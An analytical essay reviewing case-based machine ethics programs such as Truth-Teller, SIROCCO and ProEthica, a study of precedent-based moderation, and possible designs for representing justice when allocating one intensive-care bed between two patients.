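MedEthEx and METHAD use judged cases only while they are learning. Afterwards they give the doctor a verdict or a number without showing the cases behind it. Retrieval programs keep the cases and show them to the user. Such a program has to find the few cases in a large case base that bear on the new one and work out which similarities and differences matter. Truth-Teller does only the comparison. Given two cases, it writes a few paragraphs on their similarities and differences.

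### How Truth-Teller compares two cases

All of Truth-Teller's cases are dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley drew on a step-by-step version of casuistry that Carson Strong published in 1988. In Strong's procedure, one first identifies the principles and professional duties involved, the possible actions, and the ways cases of that kind can differ morally. For each action, one then thinks of a clear case in which it would be right, and asks which of these clear cases is closest to the present one. Truth-Teller doesn't carry out the whole procedure, but it makes the kind of comparison the last step requires.

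In McLaren and Ashley's main example, Victor is a young lawyer with his own practice. A client needs a complex transaction of a kind Victor has never handled, and he has to decide whether to tell the client about his inexperience. Terry coaches a Little League team. Halfway through the season, he discovers that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and he has to decide whether to ignore this.

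The program cannot read these stories, so a person first has to encode who would tell the truth, who would hear it, who else the decision affects, and how these people are related, choosing from about 80 relationships. The person also enters the possible actions and the reasons for each. Every reason belongs to a hierarchy with four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*.

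| | Reasons to tell the truth | Reasons to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | The client's right to know about his inexperience; the client's right to information as a consumer; avoiding some unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Money; professional status |
| Terry | Setting the children an example of honesty; upholding the rules of the game, for the players on other teams | Competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

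Truth-Teller then works in four phases. It first aligns the two cases by pairing their corresponding elements. Victor's client has a right to disclosure, and Terry's opponents are entitled to a game played by the rules. Both reasons fall under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program pairs them and treats fairness as the cases' shared reason for telling the truth. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

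In the second phase, the program qualifies the reasons by tagging them with what makes them more or less weighty. It records how critical the consequences are, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, whether the reason is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. The program rates Victor's disclosure reasons high for trust and duty because a client depends on a lawyer. Terry has no such relationship with the players on other teams, so it rates his fairness reason average.

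One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it does better on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and worse on none of them. Victor's fairness reason is stronger than Terry's because it involves more trust and duty and the two are equal on everything else. This comparison doesn't require assigning weights to the factors. If one reason involved more trust and the other more altruism, with equally critical consequences, neither would be stronger, which seems sensible.

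Taken literally, though, the definition can rank each of two reasons above the other. A selfish reason with grave consequences would rank above an altruistic one with minor consequences on the first test and below it on the second. MedEthEx's rule has the same problem with an operation that both harms and benefits the patient. Truth-Teller may mostly avoid this problem because it handles pairs of cases with very different stakes separately.

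The third phase, marshalling, selects what to show the reader. The program assigns the pair of cases to one of five contexts. In three of them the cases are comparable, because they share reasons on both sides, share reasons on one side only, or both have critical consequences. In the other two they are incomparable, because they share no reasons or because far more is at stake in one of them. Victor and Terry share fairness as a reason to speak and benefit as a reason to keep quiet, so the program starts with what they have in common and then gives arguments that each man has the stronger case for telling the truth. The fourth phase, interpretation, turns this material into English sentences.

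The finished text gives one argument for Victor, that his relationship with his client involves greater trust and duty. It gives four for Terry: he can set children an example, the advantage he would give up is probably small, principles support all of his reasons for telling the truth, and none of those reasons is selfish. Victor's hope of future goodwill counts against him on the last two points.

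The text omits two reasons that are in the program's input: the harm that an inexperienced lawyer might do to his client and the distress that exposure would cause Sammie. Both would have supported the argument that Victor has more reason to speak than Terry, and a client would probably care more about the harm than about anything else on the list.

Fairness also covers acts as different as telling a customer about one's limitations and keeping to an age limit in a children's league. The program represents both by a label and a list of people who benefit. It doesn't record what the other teams lost while Sammie was playing, or how much each person affected ought to get.

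Truth-Teller handles a pair of cases differently when their stakes are far apart. In one case, Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper, who has murdered two of his three ex-wives. The man asks where the third, Judy, lives, and she is Josh's neighbour. When the program compares Victor's case with Josh's, it begins with the difference in consequences and reports that the dilemmas are hard to compare because a life is in danger in one of them. It gives no argument about which man has the stronger reason to tell the truth.

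### What the ethicists thought of the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's texts from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The ethicists first graded each of 22 texts separately. The program had written 20 of them, about random pairs of cases, and a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two. The graders knew that the set was mixed but not which texts were which. They then graded five comparisons between Victor and other people as a single set.

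| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program was "somewhat successful", which seems about right. They noted that two human texts were too few for a proper comparison and that the people and the program had not written about the same pairs of cases. The five graders they thank include Strong, who probably saw value in comparing cases but also knew better than most what a good comparison looks like.

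Several graders complained about the program's inability to test hypotheticals, such as whether its comparison would change if Sammie were three years over age. They also questioned some of the abstract matches. One doubted that raising one's professional status and making money belong together merely because both produce a benefit. McLaren and Ashley thought that people reflecting on a dilemma may look for exact matches between reasons, and so have little interest in many of the program's abstract similarities. The match on fairness between Victor and Terry looks open to the same doubt.

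### SIROCCO: finding the cases first

Truth-Teller is of little use to somebody who doesn't know which past case to compare their problem with, but SIROCCO searches for relevant cases. Its case base comes from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), whose Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on whether engineers acted ethically in specific situations. The society's president appoints the board's seven licensed members to interpret the NSPE code of ethics. NSPE's searchable archive now holds more than 650 of the board's opinions.

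These opinions suit a retrieval program well because the board explains its decisions by citing provisions of the code and earlier opinions. These citations show what experts considered relevant in each case.

SIROCCO cannot read the board's opinions as written, so people transcribed the cases into a restricted language. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) describes this language, which its designers meant to be limited but expressive enough for a wide range of dilemmas. Each case is written as a chronology of facts. The transcribers also recorded which facts the board had tied to which principle. SIROCCO uses these links, McLaren's extensional definitions, to get from the facts of a new case to the principles that may apply.

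Suppose that the board cited the duty to protect the public in several opinions, and each time linked it to two facts: an engineer learned of a danger, and a client then asked the engineer to keep quiet about it. A new user describes an engineer who finds corroded beams while inspecting a house for sale, and whose client wants the report kept confidential. Because the same two facts appear in the same order, the program has grounds to suggest both the duty and the earlier opinions, even if none of those opinions mention beams or houses.

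SIROCCO retrieves cases in two stages. In such designs, a quick comparison usually narrows the case base to a manageable number of candidates, and a slower, more careful comparison then examines them. SIROCCO uses structural mapping, which matches facts according to how they relate to each other. For example, a client who asks for silence after the engineer finds a danger differs from one who asked for confidentiality before anyone knew of a danger, even though a list of the facts would look much the same in both cases.

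A case base always has a nearest case, even if it bears little resemblance to the new one. In *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows* (2001), McLaren and Ashley concluded that SIROCCO would sometimes do better to report that it had nothing relevant to suggest. They added three rules that decide whether to offer advice based on how well the cases matched, and found in experiments that such rules can improve the program's advice overall. Withholding advice after a poor match seems especially important in ethics, where an inexperienced user may not notice that a precedent is irrelevant. METHAD has no equivalent rules and always returns a number.

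McLaren tested whether the links between principles and facts helped SIROCCO identify relevant principles and past cases. He removed the links from a copy of the program and compared the two versions, a method known as an ablation experiment. The full version was better at predicting which principles and cases were relevant to new problems. It also did better than a program that searched the full text of the opinions without using such links.

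The ablation is more informative than the comparison with a text search because the two versions of SIROCCO differ only in the information about how the board had applied its principles. This information must therefore account for the better predictions. SIROCCO's lead over the text search could have several causes, since the two differ in many ways, including the human effort that went into transcribing every case for SIROCCO.

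The drawback is that somebody has to translate every case, including the new one, into the restricted language. A user who leaves out a fact, or cannot express it, may get the wrong precedents without knowing it. The work of transcription would also make it hard to extend the program to medicine or law, where a hospital or bar association would first have to develop its own language.

### ProEthica: extracting the cases with a language model

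ProEthica works from the same board's opinions but has a large language model read them. Rauch first outlined the system in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (2025), proposing to combine a language model with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of thing in a field and the relations between them. The ontology was meant to limit the model's tendency to invent content and give inconsistent answers. Rauch reported that early tests looked promising but gave no numbers.

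The later version breaks every case into nine kinds of component. Rauch and Weber explain that a professional role brings general principles, which lead to specific obligations. States and resources describe the situation and the knowledge available in it. Events prompt people's actions, while capabilities and constraints determine what people can and may do.

The worked example is board case 24-2, on an engineer's use of artificial intelligence. The model extracts information from the text in three passes, covering first the situation, then the norms, then the course of events. A user reviews the results of each pass.

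| Pass | Component | Items found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| | States | 16 | The engineer lacks competence in AI |
| | Resources | 29 | A provision of the society's code |
| Norms | Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| | Obligations | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
| | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify work beyond one's competence |
| | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
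| Course of events | Events | 3 | The client requests an AI design |
| | Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

Rauch and Weber give the total as 134 items, although the counts in their table add up to 133. The last pass also yields 18 relations between items. Twelve concern order in time, such as the client's request coming before the engineer's decision, and six are causal, such as a lack of competence leading to a breach of an obligation.

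This is far more than Truth-Teller recorded about Victor or MedEthEx's three numbers for each action. It is probably also more than a committee can use, since a committee cannot tell from a list of 18 principles which of them decided the case. The system then narrows the list. In case 24-2, it picks out two tensions between principles, such as efficiency against competence, and two conflicts between obligations, such as delivering on time against checking the work. It also identifies six actions people took and five alternatives they did not pursue, including hiring a specialist and turning the project down. The alternatives are particularly useful because people in a dilemma often overlook an option.

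Over half of the 133 items concern norms, and the model extracted the items from text that included the board's own analysis and conclusions. It is easier to find the duty to protect the public in an opinion that discusses it than to recognise from the facts alone that the duty applies, as a committee with a new problem must do. Rauch and Weber say that decided cases like this one serve to validate the system and add to its precedents. They were still planning an interface that would build scenarios from a user's own description.

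### Does ProEthica find the right precedents?

To search for similar cases, ProEthica converts each component into a separate embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Users can look for cases that involve the same principles, or in which someone in a similar role acted differently, and can trace a high similarity score to the items that produced it. A simpler program could compare one embedding for each section of an opinion, but users couldn't tell from the score what made two cases similar.

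*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) tested this on 119 of the board's cases by checking whether the program found the precedents that the board itself had cited. Methods that used the structured components found them at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection and did better than embeddings of whole sections.

A multiple of the random rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the program picks. If it hypothetically picked 10 of the other 118 cases, random selection would find about 8% of the cited precedents on average, so 3 to 8 times that rate would be between 25% and 68%. If it hypothetically picked only 5, the same multiples would give between 13% and 34%. An engineer who relied on the program alone could therefore miss a large part of what the board considered relevant. The full archive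 is also more than five times as large as the test set, so it may contain more irrelevant cases that the program could pick instead of relevant ones.

The comparison with section embeddings is more useful than the comparison with chance, because a committee could easily set up an embedding search today. It suggests that the extraction adds something beyond an opinion's general subject. The result may carry over less well to new problems if the components used for searching came from the board's discussion as well as the facts, because the discussion names the principles that link a case to its precedents.

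The board's citations are a reasonable but incomplete standard for testing ProEthica's retrieval. The board finds precedents mostly by hand, so it presumably misses some. The test would count it as an error if ProEthica retrieved a relevant opinion that the board had overlooked, although finding such opinions is the best reason to have the program. ProEthica would also get full credit for retrieving a cited precedent that every board member would have remembered. The test measures how well the program imitates the board's research, so a program could score well without improving any of the board's decisions.

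In the example of case 24-2, the system offers a comparison with 23 similar precedents, which would take a volunteer committee a long time to read. Ranking the three most instructive ones at the top would help more than finding a larger share of the relevant precedents. The most instructive case may well be one with a different outcome, because it shows where the board drew the line.

Rauch's dissertation also reports a user study, in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of the system's five views of a case helpful for analysing it. This is encouraging, since such software can easily give users too much detail. But people can find an analysis helpful and still make the same decision they would have made without it. The system is also meant for ethics committees, whose members may already know the precedents and want something different from it than these evaluators did.

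### Do precedents change what people decide?

The evidence so far concerns the quality of comparisons and searches. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tests the decisions themselves, examining whether people and language models better match a community's standards when they work from its past decisions rather than its written rules. The study covers content moderation rather than professional ethics, but its design would suit an ethics adviser. The latest version, a conference paper from August 2025, has 95 participants.

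The 35 participants from Reddit, a site of separate discussion communities, decided whether to keep or remove comments from a community they frequented. A decision counted as correct if it matched what had actually happened to the comment. The other 60 came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Their correct answer was the average rating, rounded to a whole number, that people with similar experience of toxic posts had given in an earlier study.

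Some participants saw the written guidelines and ticked those that applied. Others saw the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one, each with its decision, and marked which were real precedents. Chen and Zhang told them to exclude a case if a critical difference made its reasoning inapplicable to the new one, even if both cases might end the same way. The new case then received the most common decision among the selected precedents. For example, if someone selected three comments that moderators had removed and two that they had kept, the decision was to remove the new comment. In a tie, the new case received the same decision as the most similar precedent.

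The language model, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, also classified each of the 15 past cases as relevant or not, one at a time, and the same vote decided the outcome. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over decisions based on the guidelines.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
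| Toxicity: has seen toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity: has seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |

The gains are large, and people and the model show much the same pattern, which is reassuring. But some of the gains rest on very little data. Each participant judged ten items, and the human result for the Coronavirus community comes from a single batch of ten comments, judged by about three people under each condition. A gain of 23.3 points would then be 7 more correct judgements out of 30, and it only just reaches the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.045).

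In the AmItheAsshole community, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Of the five communities, it is the closest to ethics, and precedents helped least there. That should be treated as weak evidence about ethical judgments, because participants were deciding whether comments broke the community's rules, not judging the conflicts. Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's moderators are so lenient in doubtful cases that there was less ambiguity for precedents to resolve.

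They also recalculated the results as if people had seen only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most similar past cases. No number was best for every group. Accuracy levelled off in most groups, in one as early as 3 cases, but in the Games community it was still rising at 10. With very few cases the results were erratic, since one misleading case could decide the outcome. An adviser that shows its user only the closest precedent would probably have the same weakness.

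The most important result for advisers concerns the decisions participants made themselves after selecting their precedents, which could depart from the vote. In the four groups where the vote had beaten the guidelines, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on the guidelines. Participants had looked at 15 past cases and picked out those that applied, yet they did about as well as people who had seen none. In AmItheAsshole, the free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points, but the vote did not.

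This result is discouraging for Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and ProEthica, which all give users precedents to think about and leave the decision to them, but it is not conclusive. Chen and Zhang compare both the vote and the free decisions with the guidelines, but they report no direct test of one against the other, and samples this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. The participants were also paid to get through ten items in well under an hour, and a committee that spends an evening on one case may get more from the precedents it reads.

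Chen and Zhang did not test letting the language model decide freely, because 15 cases with their instructions would not fit into a single request. Current models can take in far more text, so the test is now possible, but finding out whether the precedents influenced the model's answer would require a further experiment.

This experiment used a simple retrieval method that compared embeddings of the whole text. It may have worked because a Reddit comment is short and contains nearly everything a moderator needs. Engineering opinions are long, and ProEthica's better results with separate components suggest that whole-text similarity works less well for them.

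The standard for success also differs between forum moderation and professional ethics. Chen and Zhang treat past decisions as correct, which makes sense when the aim is to moderate a forum as its members would want. That standard favors a method that copies past decisions over one that gives people a page of rules. A professional ethics board also wants to be consistent, since engineers need to know what it expects, but it sometimes concludes that an earlier opinion was wrong. If it had to follow the majority of its precedents, it would repeat the mistake and add another wrong precedent for later cases.

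## Why is justice hard to represent, and how could it be added?

MedEthEx and METHAD leave out justice, and Truth-Teller has only a label for fairness. These programs would therefore give little help to a committee that has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it.

MedEthEx did not need the principle of justice for its single-patient dilemma. METHAD covers many more types of dilemma, but its designers deliberately left justice out. Meier and colleagues point out that justice, Beauchamp and Childress's fourth principle, requires a fair distribution of health-care resources, but philosophers disagree about what is fair. Libertarian theories emphasise individual freedom and choice, communitarian theories the welfare of the group, egalitarian theories equal access, and utilitarian theories the greatest total well-being. The four principles are meant to let clinicians avoid debating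 fundamental moral theories, but the principle of justice raises a similar debate.

Their other reason is political, since countries differ on how to distribute health care. Britain's National Health Service offers treatment to everyone and decides what to provide partly by counting quality-adjusted life years, which give a year in poor health less weight than a year in good health. The United States has traditionally left people to protect their own health. National guidelines on who should get intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic also differed widely. A rule for fair distribution would have imposed one country's policy on hospitals elsewhere, so METHAD judges each patient separately and leaves the user to decide, for example, whether a treatment costs too much.

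Meier and colleagues add that distributive justice matters little in most discussions of individual cases. That is probably true when a patient refuses a transfusion, but it is less clear when a family asks for futile treatment, since a patient who spends weeks on a ventilator occupies a bed that somebody else may need. They also suggest that advisory programs could one day be valuable in emergencies that require more moral decisions than people can make. Beds and staff run short in such emergencies, so justice would be the principle an advisory program needed most.

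If the committee asked METHAD about the two patients separately, the program would presumably recommend intensive care for both. METHAD was not trained to compare patients with each other, so a higher number for one patient may not be a good reason to give that patient the bed.

An experiment with small robots shows what can happen when designers don't give a robot a rule for choosing between people. A robot had to reach a target while keeping another robot, which stood in for a human, from falling into a hole. It succeeded every time. The experimenters then added a second robot to stand in for another human. They explain on Robohub that they thought hard about which one the robot should rescue and decided not to program a rule. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, and it saved neither in the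 other 42%. Picking one at random and sticking with that choice would probably have worked better.

### Fair shares and fair procedures

Distributive justice concerns who gets what, and procedural justice concerns how people reach the decision. A committee can get one right and the other wrong. For example, it might give a hospital bed to the right patient after hearing only from that patient's doctor. Or it might consult everyone and document everything but still adopt an indefensible rule.

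METHAD leaves out distributive justice, but Meier and colleagues took procedural justice seriously. They cite research in which people cared as much about a fair process as about a fair outcome, whether or not they agreed with the result. They think a program's process is fair only if the training cases represent patients without systematic bias, the program is transparent enough for everyone involved to retrace a recommendation, and users can control it by changing its inputs and ideally its workings. People must also be able to override its decisions or appeal against them.

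Drawing lots belongs to both kinds of justice. John Rawls used the term "pure procedural justice" for situations with no independent standard for the right result, where any outcome of a fair procedure is fair. A lottery between two patients with equally strong claims seems to fit. But if one patient's claim is stronger, that claim provides an independent standard, and the lottery's result may not meet it.

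### One bed and two patients

Suppose two patients want the same bed. Patient A has a 0.4 probability of surviving with it and will certainly die without it. Patient B has a 0.95 probability of surviving with it and a 0.5 probability without it.

| Option | A's chance of survival | B's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed to A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Bed to B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
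| Draw lots | 0.20 | 0.725 | 0.925 |

Someone who wants to maximise the number of survivors would give the bed to B. Someone who prioritises the worse off would give it to A, who has no chance otherwise. Someone who thinks each patient should have an equal chance would draw lots.

The differences in expected survivors are small. Always choosing B saves, on average, one more life per twenty such pairs of patients than always choosing A, and one more per forty pairs than drawing lots. But A has a 40% chance of living if chosen and no chance otherwise.

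Three accounts of fair allocation suggest what a program would need to represent. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress distinguish a formal principle of justice from material ones. The formal principle requires treating equals equally, but it does not specify in what respects people have to be equal. Material principles supply criteria for this, such as need, effort, contribution or merit.

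Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel go into more detail in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009). They discuss eight simple principles in four groups:

- treating people equally, by lottery or first come, first served
- favouring the worst off, by choosing the sickest or the youngest
- maximising total benefit, by saving the most lives or the most years of life
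- promoting or rewarding usefulness to society, by favouring people whose work others need or who have contributed in the past

They argue that none of these is sufficient and propose a combination that favours younger people, who have not yet lived a complete life, and also considers prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in some emergencies, usefulness. They reject choosing the sickest as a principle, partly because it ignores how much the treatment would help. Their system could not yet give an answer about A and B because the example does not give the patients' ages.

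John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A person has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, not merely when it would be useful for them to have it. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, such as a bed, one has to go without, but a lottery at least gives them equal chances. Broome also thinks that a large enough benefit can outweigh fairness.

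On this view, whether A's treatment is fair depends on what everyone else gets, so a program cannot determine it from A's case alone. By contrast, a program can score harm, benefit and respect for autonomy one patient at a time, as MedEthEx does.

### A single value for justice

The smallest change to MedEthEx would be to give each action a fourth duty value, for justice, from −2 to +2. But someone who wants to maximise survivors would give "bed to A" a negative value, while someone who gives priority to the worse off would give it a positive one. The person entering the value would therefore have to answer the question they are asking the program before they could use it.

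The program could instead add up the existing duty values over both patients. Suppose the committee scores each death as severe harm. Giving the bed to A then scores +2 for A and −2 for B, and giving it to B reverses the signs, so both actions get a total of 0 for nonmaleficence. Beneficence and autonomy cancel in the same way, so every duty differential is 0. MedEthEx's rule then ranks each action above the other, because the clause learned from the case of the patient with the virus only requires that no duty count too heavily against an action.

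GenEth would at least detect that something was missing. Anderson and Anderson explain that it checks whether the action the ethicist prefers does better on at least one duty. Here neither action does better on any duty, so GenEth would prompt the ethicist for more information. The obvious feature to add would be justice, which again needs a value.

More precise numbers would break the tie but not solve the problem with adding. Suppose that B's chance of survival with the bed is 0.90 rather than 0.95. Both allocations then produce 0.90 expected survivors. If A gets the bed, A's chance of survival is 0.40 and B's is 0.50. If B gets it, B's chance is 0.90 and A has none. A program that receives only the total cannot distinguish these allocations, since the total does not show who loses. Rawls similarly objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons.

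### Separate duties for need, benefit and equal chances

A better design would replace the single duty of justice with several, such as duties to give priority to the worse off (need), to save as many people as possible (benefit), and to give everyone the same chance. A simple scoring of the example might look like this:

| Option | Need | Benefit | Equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed to A | +1 | −1 | −1 |
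| Bed to B | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Draw lots | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The differentials for giving the bed to A rather than B are (+2, −2, 0). They show a conflict between benefit and need, which a single value for justice would not show. A program like GenEth could learn from judged cases how large a benefit must be to override need. This fits Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel's view that allocation requires several principles, and it would not change the form of GenEth's rules.

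The scale matters a great deal, though. In the table, need and benefit differ by the same amount, but the underlying figures do not. Without the bed, B's chance of survival is 0.5 higher than A's, a large difference in need. The bed would raise B's chance by 0.45 and A's by 0.40, a difference in benefit of only 0.05. Someone who normally cares more about benefit than need might still decide for A after seeing these figures. The program therefore needs a finer scale, and the ethicists need to agree on how to use it.

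"Equal chance" is also ambiguous. A lottery gives A and B the same chance of getting the bed, but A's chance of surviving is then 0.20 and B's is 0.725. No lottery can make these chances equal, because A's would be lower than B's even if A were certain to get the bed. An ethicist who wants survival chances to be as equal as possible should therefore give A the bed. Two people could both enter "equal chance" as the relevant feature and have different options in mind.

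### When the ethicists hold different theories

Suppose that two ethicists label the example for the program and agree about every probability. One wants to maximise survivors and labels "bed to B" as right, while the other gives priority to the worse off and labels "bed to A" as right. The program then has two identical cases with opposite verdicts.

GenEth's usual remedies, adding a feature or using a finer scale, work when the ethicists have overlooked a fact, but the ethicists have not overlooked one in this example. If they add the patients' ages, they will still disagree about two patients of the same age. The same is true of any other fact about the patients, since one can always imagine two patients who are alike in that respect and have the survival chances in the example.

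Only the labeller's ethical theory would distinguish the two cases. Adding it as a feature would make the data consistent, but the program would then learn that the bed should go to B if the doctor wants to maximise survivors and to A if the doctor gives priority to the worse off. The doctor would therefore have to choose a theory before getting any advice.

Other learning methods can hide the contradiction. If the two ethicists labelled the same facts 1 and 0, a program like METHAD that minimised squared error would output 0.5. The case would then look borderline, although both ethicists consider the answer clear.

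Anderson and Anderson hoped that GenEth would show what a disagreement is about: whether the ethicists see different features, different degrees of the same features, or different relative weights. This would help an ethics committee, which may not realise that its members agree about all the facts. But knowing that they weigh need and benefit differently does not tell them which weights to adopt. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus, but the hospital still has to decide how to use the bed even if the program gives no advice.

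### Separate values for each patient

Another design would keep the patients' outcomes separate and learn how to combine them. Each option becomes a list with one entry per claimant: (0.40, 0.50) if A gets the bed, (0, 0.95) if B does, and (0.20, 0.725) if they draw lots. One simple way to combine the entries is

$$S = p_A^{\,k} + p_B^{\,k}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the patients' chances of survival and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program learns from people's judgements. If $k$ is 1, the score is just the expected number of survivors. If $k$ is lower, raising someone's chance from 0 to 0.1 adds more to the score than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, so the program gives more priority to whoever has the worst prospects.

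| $k$ | Bed to A | Bed to B | Draw lots | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.925 | Bed to B |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.984 | Draw lots |
| 0.5 | 1.340 | 0.975 | 1.299 | Bed to A |

This formula can produce all three answers. B gets the bed if $k$ is above about 0.95, drawing lots is best if $k$ is between about 0.84 and 0.95, and A gets the bed if $k$ is lower. So people who disagree about the bed may differ only slightly in how much priority they give to the worse off. The program would also have to learn $k$ very accurately. Researchers have fitted systems to people's judgements, but such judgements may not be enough to learn $k$ that accurately.

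Of the five designs, this one best fits Broome's idea that fairness depends on a comparison between people. It shows who loses, and it can be extended to ten patients without adding ten new duties. But it does not represent Broome's reason for drawing lots. At $k = 0.9$, the lottery scores highest because it spreads the chances of survival, and an unequal lottery in which A has a 54% chance of getting the bed would score even higher. Someone who thinks that equal claims deserve equal chances would object to this. And if the program averaged the scores of the final outcomes instead of scoring the chances, a lottery could never be the best option, because its score would always lie between those of the other two.

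### A theory chosen by the institution

A hospital or health service could also choose the theory of justice and have the program apply it. Meier and colleagues omitted justice for a political reason, but this approach would make the political choice a setting in the program. A program used in two countries could then apply a different policy in each, and doctors would not have to choose a theory while deciding a case.

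Leben's *Ethics for Robots* is an example of building in one theory. He regards moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested individuals, and argues from Rawls's work for a "maximin" principle for machines such as self-driving cars and rescue drones. Maximin means choosing the option under which the worst-off person does best. If it is applied to chances of survival, A should get the bed, because the worst-off person then has a chance of 0.40, compared with 0.20 if they draw lots and 0 if B gets it.

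Maximin would still give A the bed if it raised A's chance only from 0 to 0.01, even though B's chance would fall from 0.95 to 0.50. Few hospitals would want to defend that decision to B's family, so a hospital would need to test maximin on cases like this before adopting it. Institutions can therefore still use judged cases to find where their theory gives answers they cannot accept.

After choosing a theory, a hospital must also decide what to measure. Suppose A would live another 40 years after surviving and B another 5. A hospital that maximises expected survivors would choose B, but one that maximises expected years of life would choose A, since the bed adds 0.40 × 40 = 16 expected years for A and 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 for B. Both hospitals could describe their policy as utilitarian. If the hospital also adjusts for quality of life, someone has to estimate that quality, and Meier and colleagues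 note that outsiders often underestimate it, especially for people with disabilities. Such an error could distort METHAD's advice about one patient, while in an allocation program it could repeatedly send the bed to somebody else.

This design moves the moral decision from the program to the institution, where it probably belongs. Patients can then reasonably ask who chose the theory, whether the hospital published it and how they can appeal. The answers matter more here than in the other designs because A has to accept a decision based on a theory A may reject.

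### A check that like cases are treated alike

The least ambitious design compares the committee's intended decision with its earlier ones and warns the committee if similar patients were treated differently, but it doesn't recommend an allocation. If the committee gave the bed to a patient like A last month and now intends to give it to B, the program would show the earlier case and prompt the committee to explain what has changed.

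This corresponds to Beauchamp and Childress's formal principle of justice. It doesn't require agreement on a theory of justice, because a committee can satisfy it either by always maximising survivors or by always giving priority to the worse off. It also suits a case base, which already contains the earlier decisions. It could catch injustices that no single decision reveals, such as a committee calling the same prognosis hopeless in one ward and promising in another.

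But the program still needs a list of which facts count when it compares cases, and writing that list revives part of the disagreement about material principles. Hardly anyone would accept a difference in race as a reason for treating two patients differently. Whether age should count is disputed, and Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel explicitly give it weight.

If the committee always decides by lottery, patients like A will sometimes get the bed and sometimes not. A check that compares only the results would report an inconsistency, even though the committee treated everyone alike. The program therefore has to record how the committee made each decision as well as who got the bed.

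A committee can also be consistently unfair. If it always gives the bed to the patient with the more persistent relatives, and the program counts persistence as relevant, the check will not detect the unfairness. The check is therefore useful alongside one of the other designs but a poor substitute for them.

### What GenEth learned about search and rescue

The Andersons' work includes something close to a justice dilemma. In the 2018 journal version of their GenEth article, a robot has to choose between two paths to reach people trapped after a natural disaster. The relevant features are the number of people it could save, whether they face imminent death, and the danger to the robot. GenEth learned the principle that the robot should take the path to the larger group unless only the smaller group faces imminent death, or only the path to the larger group is extremely dangerous for the robot.

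This principle combines benefit and need, and need can override numbers. It is therefore similar to the design with separate duties, although Anderson and Anderson do not present it as a theory of justice. They describe the ethicists' consensus on search and rescue in the Ethical Turing Test as particularly clear.

The principle gives little help with A and B. There is one person on each side, both may die soon, and no robot is in danger. If the committee scored imminent death as present or absent, the two options would score the same. If it scored the threat by degree, A would probably get the bed, because A is certain to die without it. The answer depends on how someone converts the probabilities, which are almost the only morally relevant facts in this example, into whole numbers. Anderson and Anderson treat probability as affecting a feature's value rather than as a separate feature,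 so this conversion happens before the principle is applied.

Rescuing people in imminent danger first also has a justification that does not apply in the hospital. The larger group may still be alive when the robot returns, so the principle may be as much about the order of rescue as about who lives. In the hospital, A will not be helped later if B gets the bed.

Even the preference for the larger group is more controversial among philosophers than the test results suggest. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that someone who can save either one stranger or five may toss a coin, which gives all six an equal chance. Most philosophers reject his view, but it shows that agreement among five ethicists does not settle the matter.

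### Can ethicists agree on cases without agreeing on a theory?

The Andersons' method can work without ethicists sharing a theory, as long as they agree about enough particular cases. Jonsen and Toulmin saw such agreement on their research ethics commission, and there is no obvious reason ethicists could not also agree about cases of scarce treatments.

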